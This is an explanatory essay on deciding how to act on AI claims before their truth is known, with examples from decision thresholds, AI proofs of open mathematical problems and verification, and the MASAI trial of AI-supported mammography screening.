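# Acting on AI claims before their truth is known, and judging them again when it is

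## Claims, verdicts and truth that arrives late

People now act on statements made by AI systems, such as that a proof is correct, a mammogram is clear or a payment is fraudulent. Often they have to act before anyone can find out whether the statement is true. The patient goes home, or the payment is blocked, and they find out weeks or years later, if at all. They therefore need to decide how to act in the meantime, and what to do about decisions that relied on a statement once it proves false.

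An ordinary e-mail filter has both problems. Suppose it classifies an incoming message as harmless. That classification is a *claim*, a statement by an AI system that is true or false and that somebody may act on. A *check* is any means of judging the claim before anyone knows the truth, such as scanning the attachment or having someone in the IT department look at the message. The result of a check is a *verdict*: accepted, rejected or inconclusive. *Ground truth* is the later fact or proof that settles whether the claim and verdict were right, such as the discovery two days later that a link in the message led to a fake bank login. The *delay* is the time between the decision and the arrival of ground truth, in this case two days. Delivering the message was a *false acceptance*, which means acting on a claim as true when it is false.

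Many filters use scores, and the *acceptance threshold* is the score a claim must reach before people or software act on it as true. *Re-adjudication* means judging a claim again, along with the decision that rested on it, once new evidence has arrived. For example, Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge finds malicious messages after delivery and neutralises them in the recipients' cloud mailboxes. If someone has already entered a password in response to a message, the purge cannot undo that.

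A claim and the decision based on it need separate judgments, because a good outcome doesn't make a decision good. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains that the outcome usually depends on how some uncertainty resolves, which the decision-maker doesn't control. A clerk who is told an attachment is safe, and opens it despite even odds of malware, has decided badly even if the claim turns out to be true.

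### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose the filter must either deliver or block each message, with the threshold at 0.5. Messages that score 0.51 and 0.99 land in the same inbox and look alike, because the filter passes on only its decision and not the score. The recipient can't tell which one is more doubtful, and nobody has a list of doubtful messages to recheck when new evidence comes in.

The alternative is a third answer, *holding open*: recording the claim as undecided, with a date or event at which somebody will judge it again. The three-way rule does this with two thresholds. Accept the claim at or above the upper one, reject it at or below the lower one, hold it in between. The idea is old. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) traces it to Chow, who gave pattern-recognition systems the option of declining to classify,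 on the condition that declining costs more than a correct answer and less than an error. (Chow's term for declining is "reject". Here, to reject a claim is to treat it as false.)

The costs of the possible mistakes determine the thresholds. In a credit example from the *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026), a bank can approve an applicant, reject the applicant or send the file to review. Approving someone who defaults costs 100, and rejecting a safe applicant costs 30. Review costs 5 if the applicant is safe and 10 if not. Correct approvals and rejections cost nothing. Let p be the probability that the applicant is safe. Approval has an expected cost of 100(1 − p) and review 5p + 10(1 − p), so approval is cheaper than review when p is above 90/95, or 0.947. Rejection has an expected cost of 30p, so it is cheaper than review when p is below 10/35, or 0.286. Between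 those values, review is the cheapest option and the bank holds the application open.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives the general formula, which comes from Yao's theory of three-way decisions. The upper threshold is the extra loss from accepting a false claim instead of holding it, divided by the sum of that loss and the extra loss from holding a true claim instead of accepting it. The lower threshold has the same form, with rejection in place of acceptance. Derner used a table of these losses to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. On household instructions, the average loss per item was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, and the system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. The advantage was smaller in two new robot domains, where it was statistically significant in only 9 of 18 comparisons. The tests covered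 text-level decisions by three small models, and each decision took eleven model calls instead of one.

A threshold rule can fail even when its formula is correct if the probabilities put into it are poor. This happened when Derner estimated the probabilities only from a vote over ten sampled answers. The vote was often unanimous, which made the estimates crude, and for two of six model configurations the robot never carried out a clear instruction.

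*A Tale of Two Thresholds*, a conference abstract by Nowak, Opalek and colleagues from May 2026, simulates what happens when the score is worse than crude, for example random. Its setting is the systematic review, in which researchers read many titles and abstracts to find the studies relevant to a medical question. Nobody reopens an excluded paper, so a wrong exclusion goes unnoticed. The simulation covered 160 reviews published by the organisation Cochrane. The researchers tuned the two thresholds on 60 of them and tested on the other 100. A classifier's output determined whether each paper was included, excluded or postponed.

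With realistic human errors in the simulation, recall (the share of relevant papers that the process keeps) stayed at 95 percent or more, and only 2 to 3 percent of papers were postponed and sent to people. When the team trained the classifier on random labels, postponements rose to 12.6 percent and recall held at 97.5 percent, so the third answer, postponement, prevented most of the harm. In a second stress test, the simulated human screeners tended to agree with the model, and recall fell below 90 percent while disagreements and postponements both stayed low. Holding a decision open catches only the doubt that shows up in a score or a disagreement, so if human and machine make the same mistake, the paper is lost and the monitored rates still look normal.

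These results come from simulated errors and a deliberately weak classifier, not a large language model, and the researchers work at Evidence Prime, an AI company that Nowak co-founded, according to the National Academies. Still, people already screen this way at the University of Oregon's HEDCO Institute, where software with confidence thresholds automatically screened 37 percent of the studies across three reviews and staff concentrated on the ambiguous ones.

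Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, objects to using confidence to decide which claims to accept. He argues that an AI system in a high-stakes domain may assert or deny a claim only with a certificate, meaning grounds that outsiders can inspect and contest. Without one, the system must answer "Undetermined", and that answer can change as the public record changes. A claim at 0.99 with no inspectable grounds therefore stays undetermined under his rule, while the bank's rule would accept it. The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because Jülich's applies to what a system may state and the bank's thresholds apply to what somebody does. A person can still act on a claim that is officially open. *Provisional action* is a step that somebody takes while a claim is open and chooses because they can undo or limit it.

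### Four ways for truth to be late

How long a claim stays open depends on where its truth will come from. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) reduces this to two yes-or-no facts about each case: whether the delay has run out, and whether anyone will ever supply the answer.

Some claims can be checked on a date known in advance, such as a forecast of Thursday's rainfall. Whoever files such a claim can include the date with it.

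Sometimes the truth arrives on an unknown date. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when a dispute ends, weeks later. If nobody has disputed a payment after ten days, it may be legitimate, or the customer may not have opened the statement yet. Prati and de Faria point out that if one kind of answer tends to arrive sooner than the other, it is over-represented among the answers already received, and any running estimate of accuracy is biased toward that kind.

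In a third group of cases, called *selective labels*, the decision itself determines whether anyone ever observes the truth. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the standard example, bail. A defendant detained before trial cannot fail to appear, so the prediction that he would have fled can't be tested. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school and job admissions, and healthcare as further cases. The record contains only one kind of mistake. A lender sees defaults among the people it approved but never finds out which of the people it turned away would have repaid, so a model that is much too strict can have no recorded mistakes. Checking a few randomly chosen cases, whatever the verdict, gives a representative sample again.

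Sometimes the truth never arrives. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied which of 2,497 cardiac arrest patients would recover neurologically if treatment continued. For 1,429 of them, there is no answer. They died after doctors withdrew life support, or after organ failure or a second arrest, and their deaths don't show whether recovery was possible. Three to five experts estimated each patient's chance of recovery. Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as a record of expert belief, not as ground truth. They also warn against the older practice of counting such deaths as failed recoveries, because a model trained that way largely learns to predict when doctors stop treatment.

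Shen and colleagues class their own case under selective labels, and the distinction is indeed not sharp, because the truth never arrives for any one rejected borrower either. In practice, the cases differ in whether somebody can obtain the missing truth by occasionally deciding the other way. A bank can lend to a few applicants it would normally turn down. A hospital can't keep patients on life support against their families' wishes to improve a dataset, and where organ failure or a second arrest intervened, continuing treatment would not have supplied the answer.

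### Deadlines and defaults

Holding a claim open indefinitely amounts to rejecting it without anyone taking responsibility for the decision. A message left in quarantine, for example, never reaches its recipient. If it is unclear when the truth will be known, or it is unlikely ever to be known, only a deadline can end the hold. The deadline needs a default action in case the evidence is still inconclusive by then.

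Microsoft keeps many kinds of quarantined email for 30 days and then deletes them permanently. Rejection is therefore the default, and a filtering mistake that nobody notices within those 30 days can't be corrected.

American rules on disputed bank transfers set the opposite default. The claims come from customers rather than AI systems, but the same structure applies. Benton (2025) explains in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* that a bank generally has 10 business days to investigate an alleged error. It can take 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount (in some cases minus up to $50) and lets the customer use the money in the meantime. The 45-day limit becomes 90 days for foreign transfers, debit-card purchases in shops and new accounts. If the customer says a transfer was unauthorised, it counts as unauthorised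 unless the bank can establish otherwise. This default puts pressure on the bank, which holds most of the records and so is best placed to settle the question.

A bank that finds no error may take back the provisional credit, but it must notify the customer. For five business days, it must also honour cheques and preauthorised payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees. This grace period limits the harm to a customer who may have spent the money in good faith.

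A deadline also stops people from repeating a check until it passes. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, analyse systems that generate an answer, score it, revise it and try again. If a task is beyond the system and each round still has at least a 5 percent chance of a misleadingly good score, then by their bound the chance of releasing a wrong answer within 20 rounds is at least 63 percent. Their remedy compares each score with those of earlier failures that had looked good, adds up the evidence over the rounds, and releases an answer only when the total passes a preset threshold. If the system reaches the maximum number of rounds first, it abstains. The guarantee holds only if those earlier failures are at least as deceptive as the new ones.

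### One decision with numbers

Suppose an AI system claims that a cheaper component meets a manufacturer's specification, and the claim has a 0.7 probability of being true. A laboratory test will settle it in two weeks. The manufacturer can sign a binding contract now, wait for the test, or order now with a right of return. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Action | If the claim is true | If it is false | Expected value |
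|---|---|---|---|
| Accept finally | +10 | −40 | −5 |
| Wait for the truth | +8 | −2 | +5 |
| Accept provisionally | +10 | −8 | +4.6 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Final acceptance yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, a loss on average even though the claim is probably true. Waiting loses 2 whatever happens but still gains the 10 if the test comes out well, so it yields 7 − 2 = 5. This is slightly better than the reversible order, which yields 7 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6.

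Let p be the probability that the claim is true, G the gain if it is, d the cost of the delay and r the cost of reversing a mistaken order. Waiting is worth pG − d, and provisional action is worth pG − (1 − p)r. Since both include pG, provisional action is better exactly when the delay costs more than the expected cost of reversal, (1 − p)r. Here the expected cost of reversal is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and the delay costs 2, so the manufacturer should wait. If the delay cost 3, it should order now.

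The size of the gain makes no difference because the manufacturer collects it whether it waits or places the reversible order. The rule holds only when waiting loses nothing beyond the delay cost. If the supplier's offer expires before the test result comes in, waiting is worth −2 and the reversible order is much better.

Without the reversible order, Yao's formula gives thresholds of 0.95 for acceptance and 0.20 for rejection on these numbers. Adding the reversible order narrows the waiting range, because provisional action beats waiting from 0.75 upwards. Provisional action also beats final acceptance at every probability below 1, an unrealistic result that comes from treating the right of return as free. If that right costs 0.5, provisional action is best only between about 0.81 and 0.98, and the binding contract is best above that.

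The rule also assumes that waiting reveals the truth, but often it yields only a second opinion. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) therefore counts the reviewer's errors against deferring. If the manufacturer's "test" is an engineer who is wrong one time in ten, the value of waiting falls from 5 to 3.1, and the reversible order, at 4.6, becomes the better choice. With selective labels, the assumption fails altogether. A bank that lends nothing until it sees whether an applicant repays will never find out, so it can learn this only by making a small first loan.

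Reversals can also fail. At a probability of 0.8, the reversible order is ahead of waiting by 0.4, but if more than one return in sixteen falls through and leaves the manufacturer with the full loss of 40, waiting is better again. The figure of 8 also excludes harm to anyone outside the firm. If the component goes into a brake that fails before the test result arrives, the right of return doesn't help the driver, even though the manufacturer gets its money back.

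## AI proofs of open mathematical problems

The manufacturer in the last example knows that its test result will arrive in two weeks, but mathematicians who receive a proof of an open problem don't know how long it will take to judge the claim. Somebody may remember within hours that the result was published decades ago, or a specialist may need months to find a bad step. A computer can sometimes check the proof first, though that settles less than it seems to. Between October 2025 and November 2026, AI companies and their users announced hundreds of such proofs, and many of the claims are still unresolved.

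### When "open" means that nobody has found the paper

The first well-known claim that AI had solved open problems was false because the solutions had already been published. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers involved admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

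Finding a forgotten paper is useful when the literature is scattered, so Olson (2025) understated the value of GPT-5's finds in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* by dismissing them as answers scraped off the internet. But Weil's post claimed both that GPT-5 had a solution to each problem and that nobody had solved it before. The second claim is about the entire literature, so one old paper refutes it, while a search that finds nothing only makes it more likely.

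Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, later started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates full solutions from partial ones, and solutions with no known precedent from those that turned out to have one. It also warns that a problem's open status is provisional. An entry can therefore change category long after its proof has been verified.

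Some AI proofs of Erdős problems were quickly found to have precedents. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI proof of problem 333, presenting it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved autonomously and before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question himself, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists problem 397 among the AI solutions of January 2026 that also had precedents. That problem had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

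The claimed solution to Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others, has held up better. Barreto and Price had a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro by 4 January 2026, and a second AI system, Aristotle, certified its logic. The proof's validity is about as settled as such claims get, but it is considered new only because nobody could find an earlier one. Liu describes the problem as open but minor, and within reach of known methods.

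In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open. According to Quanta Magazine, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. These results give a rough idea of how often an AI solution turns out to be old, which a list of contributions can't show. When an AI system produces a correct answer to this kind of problem, people should suspect that an old paper already contains it before concluding that it is new.

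### Waiting for expert readers

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, using ten questions from their own current research so that the answers were less likely to be in existing papers. They kept their own answers encrypted at first. OpenAI published attempts at all ten questions on 14 February. Six days later, *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) gave the company's answers to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but judged it incorrect after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

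Six answers are too few to estimate an error rate, and OpenAI did not run the test under controlled conditions. Its staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. More generally, checking proofs takes time. Scientific American reported that experts began questioning credible-looking answers almost as soon as the organisers decrypted their own, but that proper vetting would take days. That pace is manageable for ten proofs but not for hundreds.

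Liu, who works on a checking program called OSVerify, reports how well AI systems detected invalid proofs among 94 attempted solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of which were invalid. Each method could reject at most 5 percent of the valid solutions. Asking a single model for its opinion caught none of the invalid ones, because the only way to stay within that limit was to pass everything. A vote over 16 answers caught 36 percent. OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, caught 58 percent, or 62 percent with extra training, so even the best version missed more than a third. The models were deliberately weak, to imitate problems beyond a model's reliable ability.

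More rounds of the same check may not help, because repeated clean reviews are strong evidence only if the reviewers tend to miss different errors. Liu and two colleagues drafted an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Three leading AI systems found nothing wrong in twelve rounds of review, but OSVerify then found an error that affected three places.

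OpenAI had its next big result checked before announcing it. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that n points in the plane can have only slightly more than n pairs at distance exactly 1 (at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows). On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. The announcement came with a paper in which nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, explained it and gave their own streamlined version. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended a human-written version to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Experts had accepted the claim by the time most people heard of it, and mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

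### What a Lean certificate settles

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, this time with machine-checked proofs written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. The author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the file, the statement follows from the definitions, the axioms and any earlier results the file imports. An author who skips a step has to mark the gap with the word "sorry", and that word does not appear in the files for the ten main results.

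A proof assistant's kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant to prove. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement about the difference between two numbers that has the wrong meaning whenever the second is larger. Lean will still accept a valid proof of that statement, even though it isn't the intended theorem. A human has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, which usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

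*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement the company advertises. The first two can match exactly while the third is exaggerated, for instance because the main idea is old. Reviewers of one of the ten results, a lower bound for computing a quantity called the permanent, thought the proof was very likely correct but wanted the text to credit established methods more clearly.

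Lean can't check whether a proof is new. A partial safeguard is to compare the dates of solutions with models' knowledge cutoffs. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, assembled 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and people or AI systems have since solved 17. None of the models it had evaluated by late October has a published knowledge cutoff later than June, so none can have learned one of these solutions in training. The comparison doesn't rule out that a problem had already been solved in a forgotten paper, such as one from 1977.

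By late August the audit had gathered 18 reports on the ten results, none of which still lists a confirmed error in a main result. The reports didn't come from 18 independent readers, and the auditors took part in some of the reviews they summarise, including the one discussed below. OpenAI has withdrawn none of the ten results, but the support for them varies. A later paper by Song proves a much stronger version of the result on the closest vector problem, a question related to cryptography. OpenAI's weaker theorem follows from Song's if the definitions match. Zhou independently refuted Connes's rigidity conjecture, which OpenAI had also claimed to refute, so the conjecture would probably stay refuted even if OpenAI's proof were wrong. But Zhou found only one pair of counterexamples, so OpenAI's claim to have found an infinite family still depends on its own proof.

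The least settled result concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture. Two reviewers found no error, but one asked for major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. The formal version had passed the kernel, though it is still unclear whether the printed argument works and whether it matches the formal one. The audit's verdict is "verification incomplete", which is more useful than averaging the two reviews into a weak approval.

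### The error that a PDF reader created

One of the ten proofs was briefly thought to contain a reversed inequality. It shows that when two players play many rounds of a game at once, their chance of winning every round shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. One step concerns the rounds that remain after some have been won, and requires the average probability of *losing* a remaining round to exceed a number δ. In an earlier audit of this proof, Sienicki and Sienicki reported that the condition wrongly used the probability of winning instead.

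The auditors had worked from text that software had extracted from the PDF. In the typeset manuscript, a bar over the symbol for winning makes it mean losing, and the software had dropped the bar. Suppose the players win each remaining round with probability 0.9, and δ is 0.2. The real condition fails because the probability of losing, 0.1, is less than δ, but the garbled condition holds because 0.9 is more than δ. OpenAI had never written the garbled formula, though the auditors were right to object to it and one could build a counterexample.

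The auditors withdrew the charge in a revision dated 25 August and kept the explanation on record. Anyone who had read only the first version would have kept believing the proof was broken. Rejections therefore need rechecking as much as acceptances do, and Sienicki and Sienicki now recommend checking an objection against the original source, especially when it depends on a sign or an index.

### The right proof of the wrong problem

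On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have solved a far more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI first described its solution to reporters on a call, and for some hours nobody outside the company could check it, as The Next Web complained in *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. Later that day OpenAI released a manuscript and a Lean proof with *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

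Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). They disagree about what it settles. In OpenAI's solution, an outside force acts on the fluid, and the model constructed that force specifically to make the flow break down. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that option C of the official wording from 2000 allows this. But most specialists were working on the problem without a force, and three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that version. Whether OpenAI solved "the Navier–Stokes problem" depends on whether the name means the problem as the prize states it or the question experts care about.

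A narrower dispute concerns the certificate of about 230,000 lines. Liu notes that critics question whether its formal statement means the same as the one in the manuscript. More Lean code can't resolve that, because someone has to compare the two statements.

The problem without a force also has a claimed solution, announced on 20 November by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who used AI heavily. When Liu wrote, nobody had checked the proof independently, and its numerical part had not been released. On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open question in mathematics, as a short note and a Lean file reportedly 17 million lines long. No human will read a file that long, but if Lean's kernel accepts it and the statement, definitions and axioms are right, mathematicians could know that the hypothesis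 is true long before they understand why.

### 722 manuscripts, and what counts as a correction

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and kept the results it considered significant. A day later it withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026) credits outside experts and still gives the number of withdrawals as three.

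OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, so it had withdrawn or corrected 17 of the 722, or 2.4 percent, within days. That figure counts only manuscripts with errors that somebody had found and acted on, and the true share is probably much higher. Liu reports that OSVerify examined eleven of OpenAI's preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed. The eleven weren't a random sample, and Liu has an interest in the tool's success, but mistakes in all eleven would be unlikely if only 2 or 3 percent of the manuscripts had errors.

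The main conclusions of all eleven still held after revision. A theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong as written, and a false theorem can sometimes be made true with a small change. For example, "Every prime number is odd" is false because 2 is prime, but "Every prime number greater than 2 is odd" is true, and almost any argument for the first statement also works for the second. The 14 revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses, and an update to an outdated citation.

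If only the proof was corrected, a later theorem built on the result still stands, but if the statement changed, whoever proved the later theorem has to check whether the corrected version is still strong enough. Someone who had applied the faulty theorem about primes to the number 2 would have to start again.

A repaired proof is a new claim and needs its own check. Liu describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer in which OSVerify caught a major error. The AI system repaired it, and three further AI reviews found no errors. OSVerify then caught another error, which broke the repaired proof. If the author had stopped after the first repair and recorded "error found and fixed", the record would have been wrong.

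It is harder to say how many of the October results have been confirmed. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae. An outside team has since used the system described in *Turing Agent* (2026) to verify three more tasks from the collection, all in theoretical computer science. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines 38 of the 372 families, but it relies on partial checks and incomplete literature searches, and recommends expert refereeing. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has made an informed guess that most of the collection will prove correct or fixable, with some possibly serious errors among the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

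### Announcing early or holding back

Announcing results early takes up readers' time, while the company saves time by skipping the checks. Even the guide to the October release is about 40 pages long. Errors also spread, and the sign error undermined two further manuscripts. Outside the collection, it could have reached papers that OpenAI could not have withdrawn, written by people who had trusted the result.

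Withholding a correct result has drawbacks too. By 1 August, ten weeks after the unit-distance announcement, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* could list five papers that built on the result. In one of them, four mathematicians, including Bloom, refuted a version of another long-standing conjecture by Erdős. If OpenAI had withheld the counterexample for a year of journal review, that work would have had to wait, or someone would have had to rediscover the idea.

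Researchers who hold back a result can also be overtaken. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a breakthrough on 15 August, after almost a year on problems close to Navier–Stokes, but did not publish immediately. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The pair then published in haste, and OpenAI announced its result about a day later. Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI drew on their unpublished work, and OpenAI denies that it did. Willison (2026) quotes both sides in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

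The worst choice is to announce a result and withhold the proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that in September OpenAI said its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems but did not name them. Nobody could check that claim or build on it, yet anyone working on an open problem had to wonder whether it had already been solved.

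Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 would have come out on 6 October and some 216 would have waited. The harm from waiting depends on how long formalisation takes. The Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise. If the October proofs could be formalised nearly as quickly, a delay of some weeks would have done little harm and spared readers many of the errors. But OpenAI used its own models and a great deal of computing power to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof, and some fields lack the formal definitions that a proof would need. Results in those fields could wait a long time, and publishing them clearly marked as unchecked seems better than holding them back.

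Mathematicians can use an unchecked result without deciding whether to believe it. They prove that their own theorem follows if the result holds, and name the version of the manuscript they relied on. If OpenAI later withdraws the manuscript, their argument is still valid, though it may no longer be useful. If OpenAI corrects the statement, they know which assumption to compare with the new version.

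## AI-supported mammogram readings and the cancers found later

A specialist can check a proof by rereading it carefully enough, but rereading a mammogram can't settle whether a woman has cancer, because some tumours leave no sign on the image. That takes a biopsy, or waiting to see whether a cancer is found later, and screening programmes biopsy only women whose mammograms look suspicious.

If a reading is suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, and usually has an answer within weeks. If the reading is clear, a woman in Sweden normally waits a year and a half to two years for her next invitation. Until then, only an *interval cancer* can contradict the reading. This is a cancer diagnosed between two screening rounds, for instance because the woman has felt a lump. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found by screening and have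 higher mortality, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. A wrong "clear" is therefore more dangerous than a wrong "suspicious", and it takes longer to discover.

### Sensitivity before anyone knows the misses

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds. Calculating it requires knowing how many cancers were missed, and almost none of those are known in the first weeks after screening. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied 15,356 women in Germany whose mammograms two radiologists and an AI system read independently. The three readers together found 115 cancers, and the paper reports a joint sensitivity of 100 percent. It could hardly have been lower, because the study counted a woman as negative for cancer if no reader recommended further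 tests. The 91.3 percent reported for the two radiologists alone has the same weakness, because it is their share of the cancers that at least one of the three readers found.

The share of cancers that screening appears to have found can fall a long way with longer follow-up. In *AI as an independent second reader*, van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025) used four years of cancer-registry data on 42,100 Dutch women screened between 2016 and 2018. Double reading had found 291 cancers. Another 102 were diagnosed as interval cancers, and 187 more were diagnosed after that. The programme had found all the cancers known at the start, 74 percent once interval cancers were included, and about half of those known after four years.

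*Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) gives a slightly higher published figure for double reading, 51.7 percent. The difference amounts to nine women whom the radiologists had recalled but who were diagnosed with cancer only later, so the quick answer after a recall isn't always final either.

A longer follow-up finds more of the cancers that were missed, but it also counts more new cancers as misses, since a tumour diagnosed in 2021 may not have existed in 2017. It would therefore be wrong to treat the four-year figure as the true one and the earlier figures as mistakes.

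### The MASAI trial, as the answers came in

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised controlled trial of AI in a mammography screening programme, according to Lehnen and colleagues. Between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first scored each examination for risk. Examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists.

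Every woman therefore had at least one human reader. The trial tested whether a programme can safely drop the second reader for most women if software chooses which ones, not whether the software reads mammograms better than a radiologist.

The researchers chose the rate of interval cancers as the main outcome, so they had to wait until two years after the last woman's screening to measure it. They published other results in the meantime, and each publication supported a different conclusion.

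In August 2023, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues published a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. AI support cut the number of screen readings by about 44 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the detection rates as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

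Lång and colleagues had set the safety limit at a detection rate above 3 per 1,000. This was lenient, because a programme that normally finds 5.1 per 1,000 could miss 40 percent of those cancers and still meet it. The comparison with the control group was more reassuring, as it justified continuing the trial and showed that a large loss of detection was unlikely. Nobody could yet say whether the women sent home after a single reading were worse off, because most of the cancers that would show this had not yet been found.

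*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, reported the detection results for the whole trial in March 2025. Screening detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, now a clear difference (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent). AI-supported reading led to 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Another 23 were *in situ*, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread beyond where they arose, and about half of those were high-grade.

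By then one could reasonably say that the method found more cancers with far less reading, but not yet that it missed fewer. A method can find many more slow-growing tumours and still miss as many fast-growing ones as before, or more.

Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists* describes Swedish programmes using AI in place of the second radiologist in 2025, before the interval-cancer result was out. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* attributes the adoption in Sweden and Denmark largely to staff shortages. A programme can reverse this decision at any time by bringing back the second reader, but the decision is much less reversible for a woman whose tumour that reader would have caught. The programme can limit the damage by keeping the images and AI scores, so that a second radiologist can review the single-read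 examinations if the interval-cancer results are poor.

The final results were good. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published them in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in the paper *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the detection figures from 2025.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
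| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

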